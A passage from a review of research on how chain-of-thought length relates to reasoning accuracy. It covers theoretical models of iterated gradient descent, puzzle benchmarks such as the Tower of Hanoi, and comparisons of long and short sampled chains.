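The threshold is 1.03 training tasks per weight for α = 40 and 3.5 for α = 2, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. As a result, a prompt with more examples can lead to a larger error in the long run. With ten training tasks per weight, a prompt with 0.5 examples per weight leads to a stable error of 0.56. A prompt with 1.2 examples per weight contains enough information to find every weight exactly, but its threshold is 18.5 training tasks per weight, so the error eventually grows.

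### Checks on fully trained attention models

The theory fixes most of the attention layer's parameters in advance. To check whether that matters, Takanami and Pehlevan trained all the parameters of two one-layer models on noiseless tasks with 50 weights. One model used linear attention and the other used softmax attention, the standard kind, which makes the attention weights positive and rescales them to add up to one. They trained both models on single steps, then had them write chains of up to 20 steps on new tasks.

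Decay, saturation and overthinking appeared in both models. Overthinking was most common with few training tasks. With more tasks, the error kept falling when the prompt had many examples and levelled off when it had few. In the decay regime, the linear model's error fell almost exponentially, as predicted, while the softmax model's error fell more slowly. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that the rescaling limits how much softmax attention can change the estimate in one step. The regimes therefore hold for standard attention more reliably than the formulas for the number of steps do.

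### Learning to take several steps

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) proved in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* that training can find such a method. They considered prompts in which the number of examples exceeds the number of weights, d, by only a logarithmic factor. A one-layer linear transformer without a chain of thought can take only one step of gradient descent, and its total error grows with d. With a chain of about log d steps, the total error shrinks like a power of 1/d.

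The proof covers training on worked examples of gradient descent, starting from specially chosen parameters. At test time the model builds on its own estimates instead of the correct ones, but Huang and colleagues showed that the resulting errors add up to a small total. In their experiment with 10 weights and 20 examples, the error was close to zero with 10 steps and kept falling as they increased the number of steps to 40.

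The number of steps grows with log d in Huang and colleagues' model because they require a total error that shrinks as d grows. If ε is a power of 1/d, then ln(1/ε) is proportional to ln d. Takanami and Pehlevan instead measure error per weight, and for a fixed target and a fixed number of examples per weight, the number of steps in their model does not depend on D. In both models, a larger problem mainly increases the computation per step, since each update takes about D² operations.

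### Harder tasks and gaps in the training data

Some weights are harder to estimate because the inputs that reveal them hardly vary. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, define the hardness H of a task as the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance in the direction where they vary least. For a model trained on unlimited prompts with n examples each, and a long enough test prompt, their bound on the total error falls to ε after about

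k = ln(d/ε) / (2 ln(1 + n/(1 + H)))

steps. With 10 weights, 40 examples per training prompt and a target of 0.01, that is 3 steps if H is 10, the lowest possible value. It is 11 steps if H is 100 and 89 if H is 1,000. When H is much larger than n, doubling n roughly halves the number of steps, so a longer chain can make up for shorter training prompts.

Javanmard and colleagues trained models on inputs that varied little in some directions and tested them on inputs that varied equally in all directions. More steps increased the error, both in a one-layer model and in a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer. A mismatch between training and test data can therefore cause overthinking. Takanami and Pehlevan found that too few training tasks can also cause it, even when the tasks come from the right distribution. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) reports similar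 experiments in which longer chains during training raised the test error when feedback depended only on the outcome, but made little difference when training used supervised examples.

Javanmard and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on greatest common divisors and another on the roots of polynomials, and tested both on greatest common divisors:

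| Model | Accuracy, chains under 1,000 characters | Accuracy, chains of 1,000 to 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Trained on divisors | 75.0% | 38.4% |
| Trained on polynomials | 29.0% | 20.8% |

They conclude that longer reasoning is harmful when training did not cover the task. The comparison is weak evidence for this because each model chose its own chain lengths, so the two columns contain different questions. The longer chains probably come from harder questions, on which even the model with the right training did much worse.

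### The distance from written reasoning

Each step in these models is a list of exact numerical weights that the model stores as one token. A language model would have to write the list out. At three tokens per weight, five steps with 50 weights each would take 750 tokens, and every additional weight would lengthen the text even if the number of steps stayed the same.

The chains also repeat a single operation, whereas written reasoning usually combines different ones. Huang and colleagues leave open whether their approach can explain such combinations. Each step uses the original examples again, so a later step can correct an earlier mistake even if nothing detects it. The estimate can also be nearly right, whereas an answer for the parity of a bit string is either right or wrong. The results therefore apply best to reasoning that revises a complete draft against fixed evidence.

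It is uncertain whether ordinary language models use gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found that the order of the examples affected LLaMA-7B's predictions, while gradient descent on the same batch gives the same result in any order.

The closest parallel in models of real text comes from looped transformers, which refine a hidden state instead of writing tokens. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. As the number of loops T increased, the prediction error fell exponentially toward a floor, following L_∞ + Z e^(−zT), and the gains mostly stopped near the average number of loops used in training. According to their fit, training with more loops lowers the floor, but a model trained with twice as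 many loops also needs twice as many at inference to get equally close to its floor.

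## Tests of reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size

To test how chain length grows with problem size, researchers need problems whose size they can set, which most benchmarks don't offer. AIME problems, for example, differ in difficulty, but there is no way to say that one is twice as large as another. Models may also have seen the problems in training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) notes that models did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 although people did better, possibly because the older problems were in the training data.

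With a puzzle, a researcher can add pieces while the rules stay the same. The fewest moves needed often follow from a formula, and a program can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Size n | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
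| Checkers Jumping | Make red and blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding and jumping | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent | Pairs | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rebuild stacks of blocks in a new order | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

One more disk hardly lengthens the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi, but it roughly doubles the number of moves.

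### Token use that rises and then falls

The Apple team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, all of which are now old. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning were about as accurate or more accurate, and they used fewer tokens. Reasoning improved accuracy on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero with or without reasoning.

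At first the models wrote more as the puzzles grew. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, they wrote less, although most were well below their output length limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues regard the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with problem size.

They also looked for complete solutions inside Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles the correct solution often came early, and the model then tried wrong ones. On harder puzzles it came late, after many failed attempts. On the hardest puzzles, the chains contained no correct solution.

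In *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) had reported a similar pattern for Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents beside trees in a grid so that every row and column has the right number. They measured size by the number of cells, and a program can solve these puzzles in time proportional to that number. On the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved, their token use grew roughly linearly with size. No model solved a grid of more than 100 cells. Around that size, o3-mini's token use peaked and then fell, but the other models' did not. The linear trend may be slightly misleading because it leaves out failed attempts, which make up most of the data at the larger sizes.

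### Output limits, impossible puzzles and scoring

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blames the collapse on the design of the Apple tests. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, where the test counted every attempt with six or more pairs as a failure, even though that many pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The Apple team dropped those sizes from a revised version of its paper. It also replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

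Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker, because accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the full solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that this is well short of the limit. For ten disks, the first wrong move came at around move 100 of 1,023, which is too early for a shortage of space to explain. The limit does rule out a full solution for 13 disks, which takes 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, compared with 41,000 for 12 disks. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

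The scoring matters more, because one wrong move made the whole solution count as a failure. Even rare errors therefore make failure likely as the number of moves grows. Suppose each move has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong. Accuracy is then 86% with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. The model in this example is equally reliable on every move, and its accuracy falls only because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's risk of error per move was not the same at every size. It sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

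Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a law in which accuracy falls faster than this. They assume that small errors in attention add up along the text and produce a wrong token once they cross a threshold. The law has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

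where c is the length of the task. A model with 99.3% accuracy at one length would have 71% at twice that length and 27% at four times. The researchers compared the law with the results of about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted many of the results closely but failed completely in one case. A steep drop in accuracy can therefore come from gradually accumulating noise. The law says nothing about token use, however, so it leaves the decline in chain length unexplained.

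Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a list of all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to measure accuracy precisely. The Apple team answered that it wanted to measure how well models carry out the steps themselves, and that well-known programs like this one are probably in the training data. The minimum number of tokens depends on whether a program is accepted as an answer or the model must list every move.

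### Later models on the same puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that output limits would not affect the result. Each request started from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a limit of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they wrote the whole solution at once.

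Gemini's total token use began to fall at eight disks, partly because each run ended at the first mistake. Tokens per request also fell, which is better evidence that the model was writing less. But failure doesn't always shorten the text. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and kept writing, often moving the same disks back and forth without end.

The same team used only solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini could get 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, using few tokens. It struggled most and used the most tokens with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three. The larger boat probably allows a routine that the model can repeat, while the smaller one leaves very few safe crossings. So the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat size stays the same.

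In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models the best strategy for Checkers Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi, and asked for each move in a fresh prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini got each Tower of Hanoi move wrong at most 8% of the time with up to 12 disks. Voting among several answers can correct errors like these, and the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

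Errors on Checkers Jumping were spread much less evenly across moves. Most moves almost never went wrong, but on the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time, so voting couldn't correct them. The hard moves mostly differed between the two models. Pushkin and Abbé had the models look eight moves ahead whenever their answers disagreed. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323. In the Apple tests, accuracy had collapsed at about four checkers of each colour, which take 24 moves.

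The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer method calls the model many times and the instructions differed. The Apple team reported that giving models an algorithm did not help, but its algorithm for Checkers Jumping tried every legal move and backtracked from dead ends, so a model that followed it still had to search for the solution.

### Token use on 21 grid puzzles

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested four more recent models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, each at four levels of difficulty. The table gives accuracy and average number of tokens:

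| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84%, 4,200 | 70%, 10,200 | 58%, 17,300 | 6%, 19,900 |
| Qwen3 235B | 70%, 10,300 | 45%, 19,000 | 21%, 23,100 | 0%, 23,600 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77%, 7,700 | 53%, 20,600 | 45%, 27,000 | 0%, 36,800 |
| Kimi K2 | 77%, 10,600 | 56%, 29,700 | 41%, 43,800 | 1%, 61,300 |

Average token use did not fall for any of these models, even at the hardest level. It levelled off for Qwen3 and rose by 40% for Kimi K2, which got almost nothing right. Averages over 21 puzzles could hide a decline on some of them, and four levels are too few to locate a peak. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning models use fewer tokens on puzzles they can't solve. The decline in the Apple tests seems more likely to be specific to certain models, probably as a result of their training.

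GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models will probably solve larger puzzles before they start to fail. In all these tests, the exact sizes at which models fail are less informative than the shape of the curves.

### The number of steps and the number of states

Even within one task, size can be measured in several ways, and they don't all affect chain-of-thought length in the same way. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) separates two of these measures by describing ten tasks as finite automata. They are the run length, which is the number of state changes between the start and the answer, and the number of states. In a task about football players who swap positions, for example, the number of swaps determines the run length and the number of players determines the number of states.

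Lee and colleagues tested 15 models, some trained in long reasoning and some not, and gave them no instructions about length. For each version of a task, they grouped the answers by length and compared each group's accuracy. Accuracy peaked at a particular length, which they call the critical length, and was lower for shorter and longer answers.

The critical length rose with the run length. The correlation between them averaged 0.80 over 11 models and was at least 0.60 for each. The critical length's correlation with the number of states averaged only 0.23 and ranged from −0.88 to 0.84. Lee and colleagues found this weak effect surprising, but it fits Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for simulating an automaton, in which the length of the chain depends only on the length of the input.

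The researchers then predicted the critical length for new versions of each task and kept only answers close to that length. Average accuracy rose by up to 3.8 percentage points, and no model got worse.

The critical length is a seriously limited estimate of the optimal length because it can only be a length that the model already writes on its own. If more swaps make a model write more, the most accurate group will tend to contain longer answers too, even if a much shorter chain would have worked. As in Wu and colleagues' tests, the longest answers may also be long because the model had already gone wrong. The study gives good evidence about which kind of size matters, but weaker evidence that forcing a model to write more would lower its accuracy.

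### Chains of equalities

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied both the amount of input and the number of links a model has to follow. They gave models a list of equalities between n variables, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. Each possible pair appeared in the list with probability p. The sizes ranged from 2 to 144 variables, and for each size they tried many values of p and recorded the highest error rate.

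On puzzles with 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2's highest error rate was over 90% without reasoning and about 1% with it. The highest error rate was also about 1% for GPT-5-mini, 3.4% for an updated DeepSeek-R1, and 22% for Gemini 3 Flash, which the team classed as a model without reasoning.

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 4% of the time when the list directly stated that the two variables were equal, 58% when the shortest connection had two links, and about 85% when it had three. The last figure is far worse than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, though Zheng and colleagues describe it as close to random. More likely, the model usually answered no unless it found the two variables side by side.

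DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked when p was close to 1/n, where the connections between variables are longest. With 144 variables, that is about 72 equalities. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did worst when p was near ln n/(n − 1), or about 360 equalities. The reasoning model therefore did worse on a short list with long connections than on a list five times as long. This fits the theoretical result for pointer chasing.

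R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% for connections of three links to 0.78% for seven. A constant risk per link would give only about 0.09% at seven links, so it can't explain the rise, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to errors that multiply along the chain. The length of the shortest connection probably understates the work, because the model also has to explore links that lead nowhere. The study reports no token counts, so it is unclear whether R1 wrote enough to cover this search.

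### Counting records in long texts

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026), Shan, Hu and colleagues measured how the risk of error at each step changes with the length of the input. They hid between 1 and 20 short records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them, comparing 12 models or pairs of models with and without reasoning. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

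With reasoning, the models typically listed the records one by one. Shan and colleagues therefore modelled accuracy for N records in a passage of L tokens as

accuracy = (1 − α)(1 − γ_L)^N,

where γ_L is the probability of failure at each record and α covers failures that don't depend on the count. This is the formula for compounding error without repair, except that the risk per step now depends on the input.

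A linear increase in γ_L with L predicted accuracy at lengths left out of the fit better than a logarithmic increase did in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For the median of all models, the typical prediction error was 4.9 percentage points with the linear form and 9.0 with the logarithmic one. Two other nearly linear formulas did about as well, so the data support a roughly linear trend but don't determine the exact formula.

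If the error rate per step grows in proportion to the length of the passage, a longer passage lowers accuracy even when the number of records stays the same. For example, if a step fails 0.5% of the time in a 10,000-token passage and 1% of the time in a 20,000-token one, accuracy on 20 records falls from 90% to 82%. In the longer passage, a model could count only about ten records at 90% accuracy. Extra text can therefore raise the cost of reaching a target accuracy even when the task needs no more steps.

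The fit predicts accuracy poorly outside the range of the data. With parameters fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens, predictions for passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens were off by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. The models were also limited to 4,096 tokens of output. When Qwen had to find a single record in 100,000 tokens, 12 of its 30 attempts with reasoning reached this limit, most of them while repeating the same phrases. It was right 14 times with reasoning and 22 times without. γ_L therefore measures failure from any cause under this limit, and the share caused by missed records is unknown.

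### When length follows the training data

These results all suggest that models write more when a problem needs more steps. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) shows that this link can come from imitation. The team trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, found the shortest path, and the model learned to write such a record before its answer. The team could measure a maze's difficulty exactly by counting the operations A* needs to solve it.

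On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its chain roughly followed that of A*. This relation was weaker on mazes from other generators and disappeared for one type. The model solved five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

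The experiment shows that a correlation between length and difficulty on familiar problems need not carry over to unfamiliar ones. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, because this model had seen only one kind of maze and learned by copying complete records, whereas large models learn from a vast range of text and then from rewards for correct answers. The model also failed on 95 of the 100 open grids, and once a model has lost track of a problem, the length of its text mostly reflects when it happened to stop.

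In the Tents puzzles that large models solved, token use rose steadily with puzzle size, even though big Tents puzzles are unlikely to be in the training data. But familiarity does seem to affect accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple team suspects that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the web. A fair test for large models would compare a familiar puzzle with an unfamiliar one that needs the same number of steps.

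### Native length as an upper bound

When a model solves a puzzle correctly, its native chain-of-thought length is an upper bound on the minimum length it needs. A failed attempt gives no such bound, so the falling token counts in the Apple tests don't show that larger puzzles need less reasoning.

The bound can be very loose. At every level of the grid puzzles, Kimi K2 used two and a half to three times as many tokens as GPT-5 and was less accurate. On Tents, o3-mini wrote more at higher effort settings, even on small grids it could already solve at lower settings. Berdoz and colleagues also found that longer chains contained more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution. This checking may make the answer more reliable, so removing it could lower accuracy.

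Similarly, if a model keeps solving larger puzzles with a chain that grows linearly, the minimum length grows at most linearly and may grow more slowly or not at all. A lower bound has to come from a proof or from experiments that shorten the chain until the model fails. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's token use grew nearly linearly on problems for which they had also proved a linear lower bound, though only for a simplified model of a transformer. That proof makes their result more informative than most measurements of native length.

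## Comparisons of long and short answers to the same question

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that answers the same question twenty times writes twenty different chains, some several times as long as others. Researchers can check whether the longer chains reach the correct answer more often, without changing how the model works.

### How difficulty distorts the comparison

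Pooling answers to different questions can give a misleading result, because hard questions lead to both longer chains and more errors. In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 chains on easy questions and 1,000 on hard ones:

| Invented data | Short chains that are right | Long chains that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Hard questions | 30 of 100 (30%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
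| All questions | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) |

Long chains do better on both kinds of question but look far worse overall, because most of them are attempts at hard questions.

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, found a similar pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote more on the questions they got wrong, yet setting them to reason more improved their results on almost every benchmark. Comparing only problems of the same size doesn't remove the distortion either. In *Oolong* (2025), a test of reasoning over long texts, answers with longer chains of thought were correct less often even when the inputs were equally long, possibly because some questions were harder than others.

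Comparing several chains for the same question holds its difficulty constant, but a mistake in the reasoning can still make a chain longer and its answer more likely to be wrong. So if longer chains are wrong more often, that doesn't show that cutting them short would make their answers more accurate.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate the effect of a chain's length from that of the plan it followed. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on MATH-500 and paired chains that followed the same plan for the same question, but with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. In unpaired samples from Qwen3-4B, longer chains were less often correct (correlation −0.25). Among matched pairs from 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer chain was only 0.5 percentage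 points less accurate. For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer chain was 1.9 points more accurate.

Most of the apparent harm from length thus disappeared when the chains followed the same plan. However, this method excludes chains in which the model switches plans, so it would not detect any harm that long reasoning does by encouraging such switches.

Under one condition in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), comparing answers by the length the model chose gave the opposite result from comparing them by lengths that researchers assigned at random. The result for chosen lengths also changed sign when the researchers counted paragraphs instead of sentences as steps.

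### Accuracy by length rank

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers per question on GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, from two models with 1.5 billion parameters, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. They ranked the answers to each question by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. R1-Distill was most accurate at the fourth-shortest answer on GSM8K and the second-shortest on MATH. DeepScaleR was most accurate at the second-shortest answer on GSM8K and the shortest on MATH. Accuracy was lower among the longest answers in all four cases.

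Mathematical models in which reasoning steps can fail predict such a peak, but the token limit probably explains part of the decline here. The limit was about 8,000 tokens per answer. On MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000, so the limit probably cut off many of the wrong answers before the model could finish.

For about 10% of questions, R1-Distill's second-longest answer was right and its longest was wrong. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that excessive reasoning turns correct answers into wrong ones. But the model wrote the two answers independently, so the longest isn't a continuation of the second-longest. A model that was right 90% of the time at every length would produce this pattern on 9% of questions.

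### The shortest of twenty chains

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. For each question, the team compared the shortest chain, the longest and a random one. These are the average accuracies and token counts on the mathematics problems:

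| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4%, 7,100 | 47.7%, 12,300 | 28.9%, 19,100 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0%, 5,800 | 55.5%, 11,200 | 37.8%, 19,200 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1%, 10,100 | 68.9%, 14,700 | 56.7%, 21,900 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 83.3%, 12,800 | 78.2%, 19,000 | 58.9%, 24,600 |

The largest gap in accuracy between the shortest and longest chains was 34.5 percentage points, for the Nemotron model. A token limit can't explain these gaps, because the comparison left out chains that the models had not finished within 32,768 tokens.

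The longest chain did worse than a random one for every model on every benchmark. The shortest chain usually did better, but worse in four of the 16 comparisons. The evidence that an unusually long chain is a bad sign is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shortest chain is the best choice.

The models still wrote longer chains for harder questions. The Nemotron model averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 16,600 on the hardest third. On the hardest third of the science questions, all four models' right answers were as long as their wrong ones or slightly longer.

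### Answering from the first chains to finish

Hassid and colleagues turned their finding into a method called short-m@k. A model starts k chains in parallel and stops generating once m have finished. The final answer is the most common one among those m chains, and the shortest chain breaks any tie.

Running more chains makes the method faster when it uses only the first one to finish, because one of them is more likely to be short. But the unfinished chains also cost money. With 20 chains, the Nemotron model has written about 142,000 tokens by the time the first one finishes, more than eleven times as many as in one ordinary chain. Accuracy rises from 48% to 63%, and the user waits for about 7,100 successive tokens instead of 12,300.

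The usual way to combine several chains is to let them all finish and take a majority vote. With the Nemotron model, answering from the first chain to finish reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed. With the other three models, majority voting was better once the total exceeded 45,000 to 100,000 tokens. A vote among the first three chains to finish beat a full majority vote at every budget on the mathematics problems and took up to 33% less time.

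### Abandoned attempts

The team also counted words that often signal a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used an average of 95 such words in its right answers to mathematics problems and 352 in its wrong ones. Even among chains of similar length, the right ones mostly contained fewer of these words, which suggests that mistaken lines of reasoning explain part of the link between length and error.

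In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 chains per question from each of ten models. They subtracted each question's average to compare only chains for the same question. Shorter chains were more accurate for most of the models. The share of steps in abandoned branches was a more consistent predictor of errors than length, and predicted them for all ten models.

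They then took chains that had led DeepSeek-R1 to wrong answers, cut each one off after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue from there. When they cut after the first abandoned branch, the model reached the right answer 21% of the time with the branch left in and 29% with it deleted. When they cut after the last one, the figures were 10% and 24%. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped almost as much as deleting it.

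This experiment shows that a failed attempt can harm the reasoning that follows it. The experiment included only chains that had ended in a wrong answer, so the effect in a typical chain may be smaller.

### Questions that a model solves some of the time

If a model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, the length of its chain of thought can't make any difference to accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded at multiplying numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve, whatever the length of its chain.

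He, Zhou and colleagues compared long and short answers in *To Think or Not to Think* (September 2026), using 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models. They sorted the questions in GSM8K and MATH-500 by how often the model was right. On questions the model solved more than 25% and at most 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers, or slightly below it. Length made little difference on easier or harder questions.

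These curves are based on few questions, since only 20 to 36 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 fell into the middle group, depending on the model. The researchers also measured each answer's length relative to the average length of the correct answers, which makes a peak near that average likely whenever wrong answers vary more in length than correct ones.

They used the result to design a training method, CARE, which decides separately for each question whether to reward shorter or longer answers. The model writes 16 answers, and the program compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward for an answer is then

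reward = y + d × L/L_max,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is its length, and L_max is the limit of 6,144 tokens. The direction d is −1 if the shorter half was more accurate, +1 if the longer half was, and 0 if they were equal. When d is −1, a correct answer of 1,536 tokens earns 0.75 and one of 3,072 tokens earns 0.5.

The table gives average accuracy and length on MATH-500 and three recent competitions:

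| Model | Before training | Trained for correctness only | Trained with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,600 | 41.2%, 9,000 | 43.8%, 8,200 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,100 | 54.8%, 7,800 | 57.4%, 6,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,400 | 59.6%, 7,700 |

Compared with training for correctness alone, CARE improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points and shortened the chains by a further 8 to 11%. Training for correctness alone produced most of the total reduction in length, probably in part because of its 6,144-token limit.

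Rewarding short answers on every question, or long answers on every question, worked less well. Always rewarding short answers shortened Qwen3-4B's chains at first, but then its wrong answers grew longer again. Always rewarding long answers led to more repetition.

The signal CARE uses is noisy. When the researchers recalculated it from 8 of the 16 answers, it kept its direction in only about three quarters of the cases where all 16 answers had shown a direction.

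### Models that differ in the sign of the effect

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had six models solve 100 programming tasks in numbered steps. On the 14 hard tasks, the correlation between the number of steps and success was +0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and +0.22 for o3-mini, but −0.52 for QwQ and −0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. On the other 86 tasks, the correlation was close to zero for every model.

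The correlations on hard tasks are weak evidence because they rest on very few successes. Gemini solved four of the 14 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 only two. The correlations are also calculated across different tasks, so differences in difficulty may partly explain them.

The result also depends on whether length is measured in steps or words. On a hard task, Gemini averaged 13.8 steps of 44 words (about 610 words in total) when it succeeded and 8.1 steps of 67 words (about 540) when it failed. QwQ used fewer but longer steps when it succeeded, so its total was about 190 words either way.

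Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, found similar differences on mathematics and science questions. On the harder half of the questions, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time with long chains and 22% with short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right 48% of the time with long chains and 61% with short ones. On the easier half, short chains did better for all eight models. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm determines whether a model can make use of a long chain. Questions within each half still vary in difficulty, which would tend to make long chains look worse, so Qwen3-32B's better results with long chains are stronger evidence than DeepSeek-R1's better results with short ones.

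### Choosing an answer, spotting errors and cutting a chain

A long chain can signal a likely error whether it is long because the question is hard or because the model took a wrong turn. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used length to distinguish wrong answers from right ones on MATH-500 and succeeded in 84 to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. Length became less reliable for all eight models when applied to a different benchmark, so a threshold that works for one kind of question may fail on another. *U-Space* (2026) also found that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap heavily, which makes length a poor guide to whether any single answer is right.

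Length can also help choose among several answers, as Hassid and colleagues showed, but not for every model. When Feng and colleagues picked the shortest of 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem, most models improved but gpt-oss-120B did not. They regard this as causal evidence, but choosing among finished answers only uses the existing correlation and doesn't change the length of any chain.

These comparisons don't show that cutting a chain short would improve its answer. Suppose a model writes 20 chains on one question. Twelve end within 7,000 tokens, and ten of those are right. The other eight run longer, and three of them are right. Choosing one of the twelve short chains at random gives 83% accuracy, compared with 65% for choosing from all 20. But if a limit stopped every chain at 7,000 tokens, the eight long ones would have no answer and accuracy would fall to 50%. It would fall less,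 or even rise, if the model could often answer correctly from an unfinished chain, but testing that requires an experiment that cuts the chains.

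## Experiments that change the length of the chain

Researchers can change the length of a chain in six main ways, and each keeps different things the same:

| Intervention | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for brevity | Model and question | The method the model uses |
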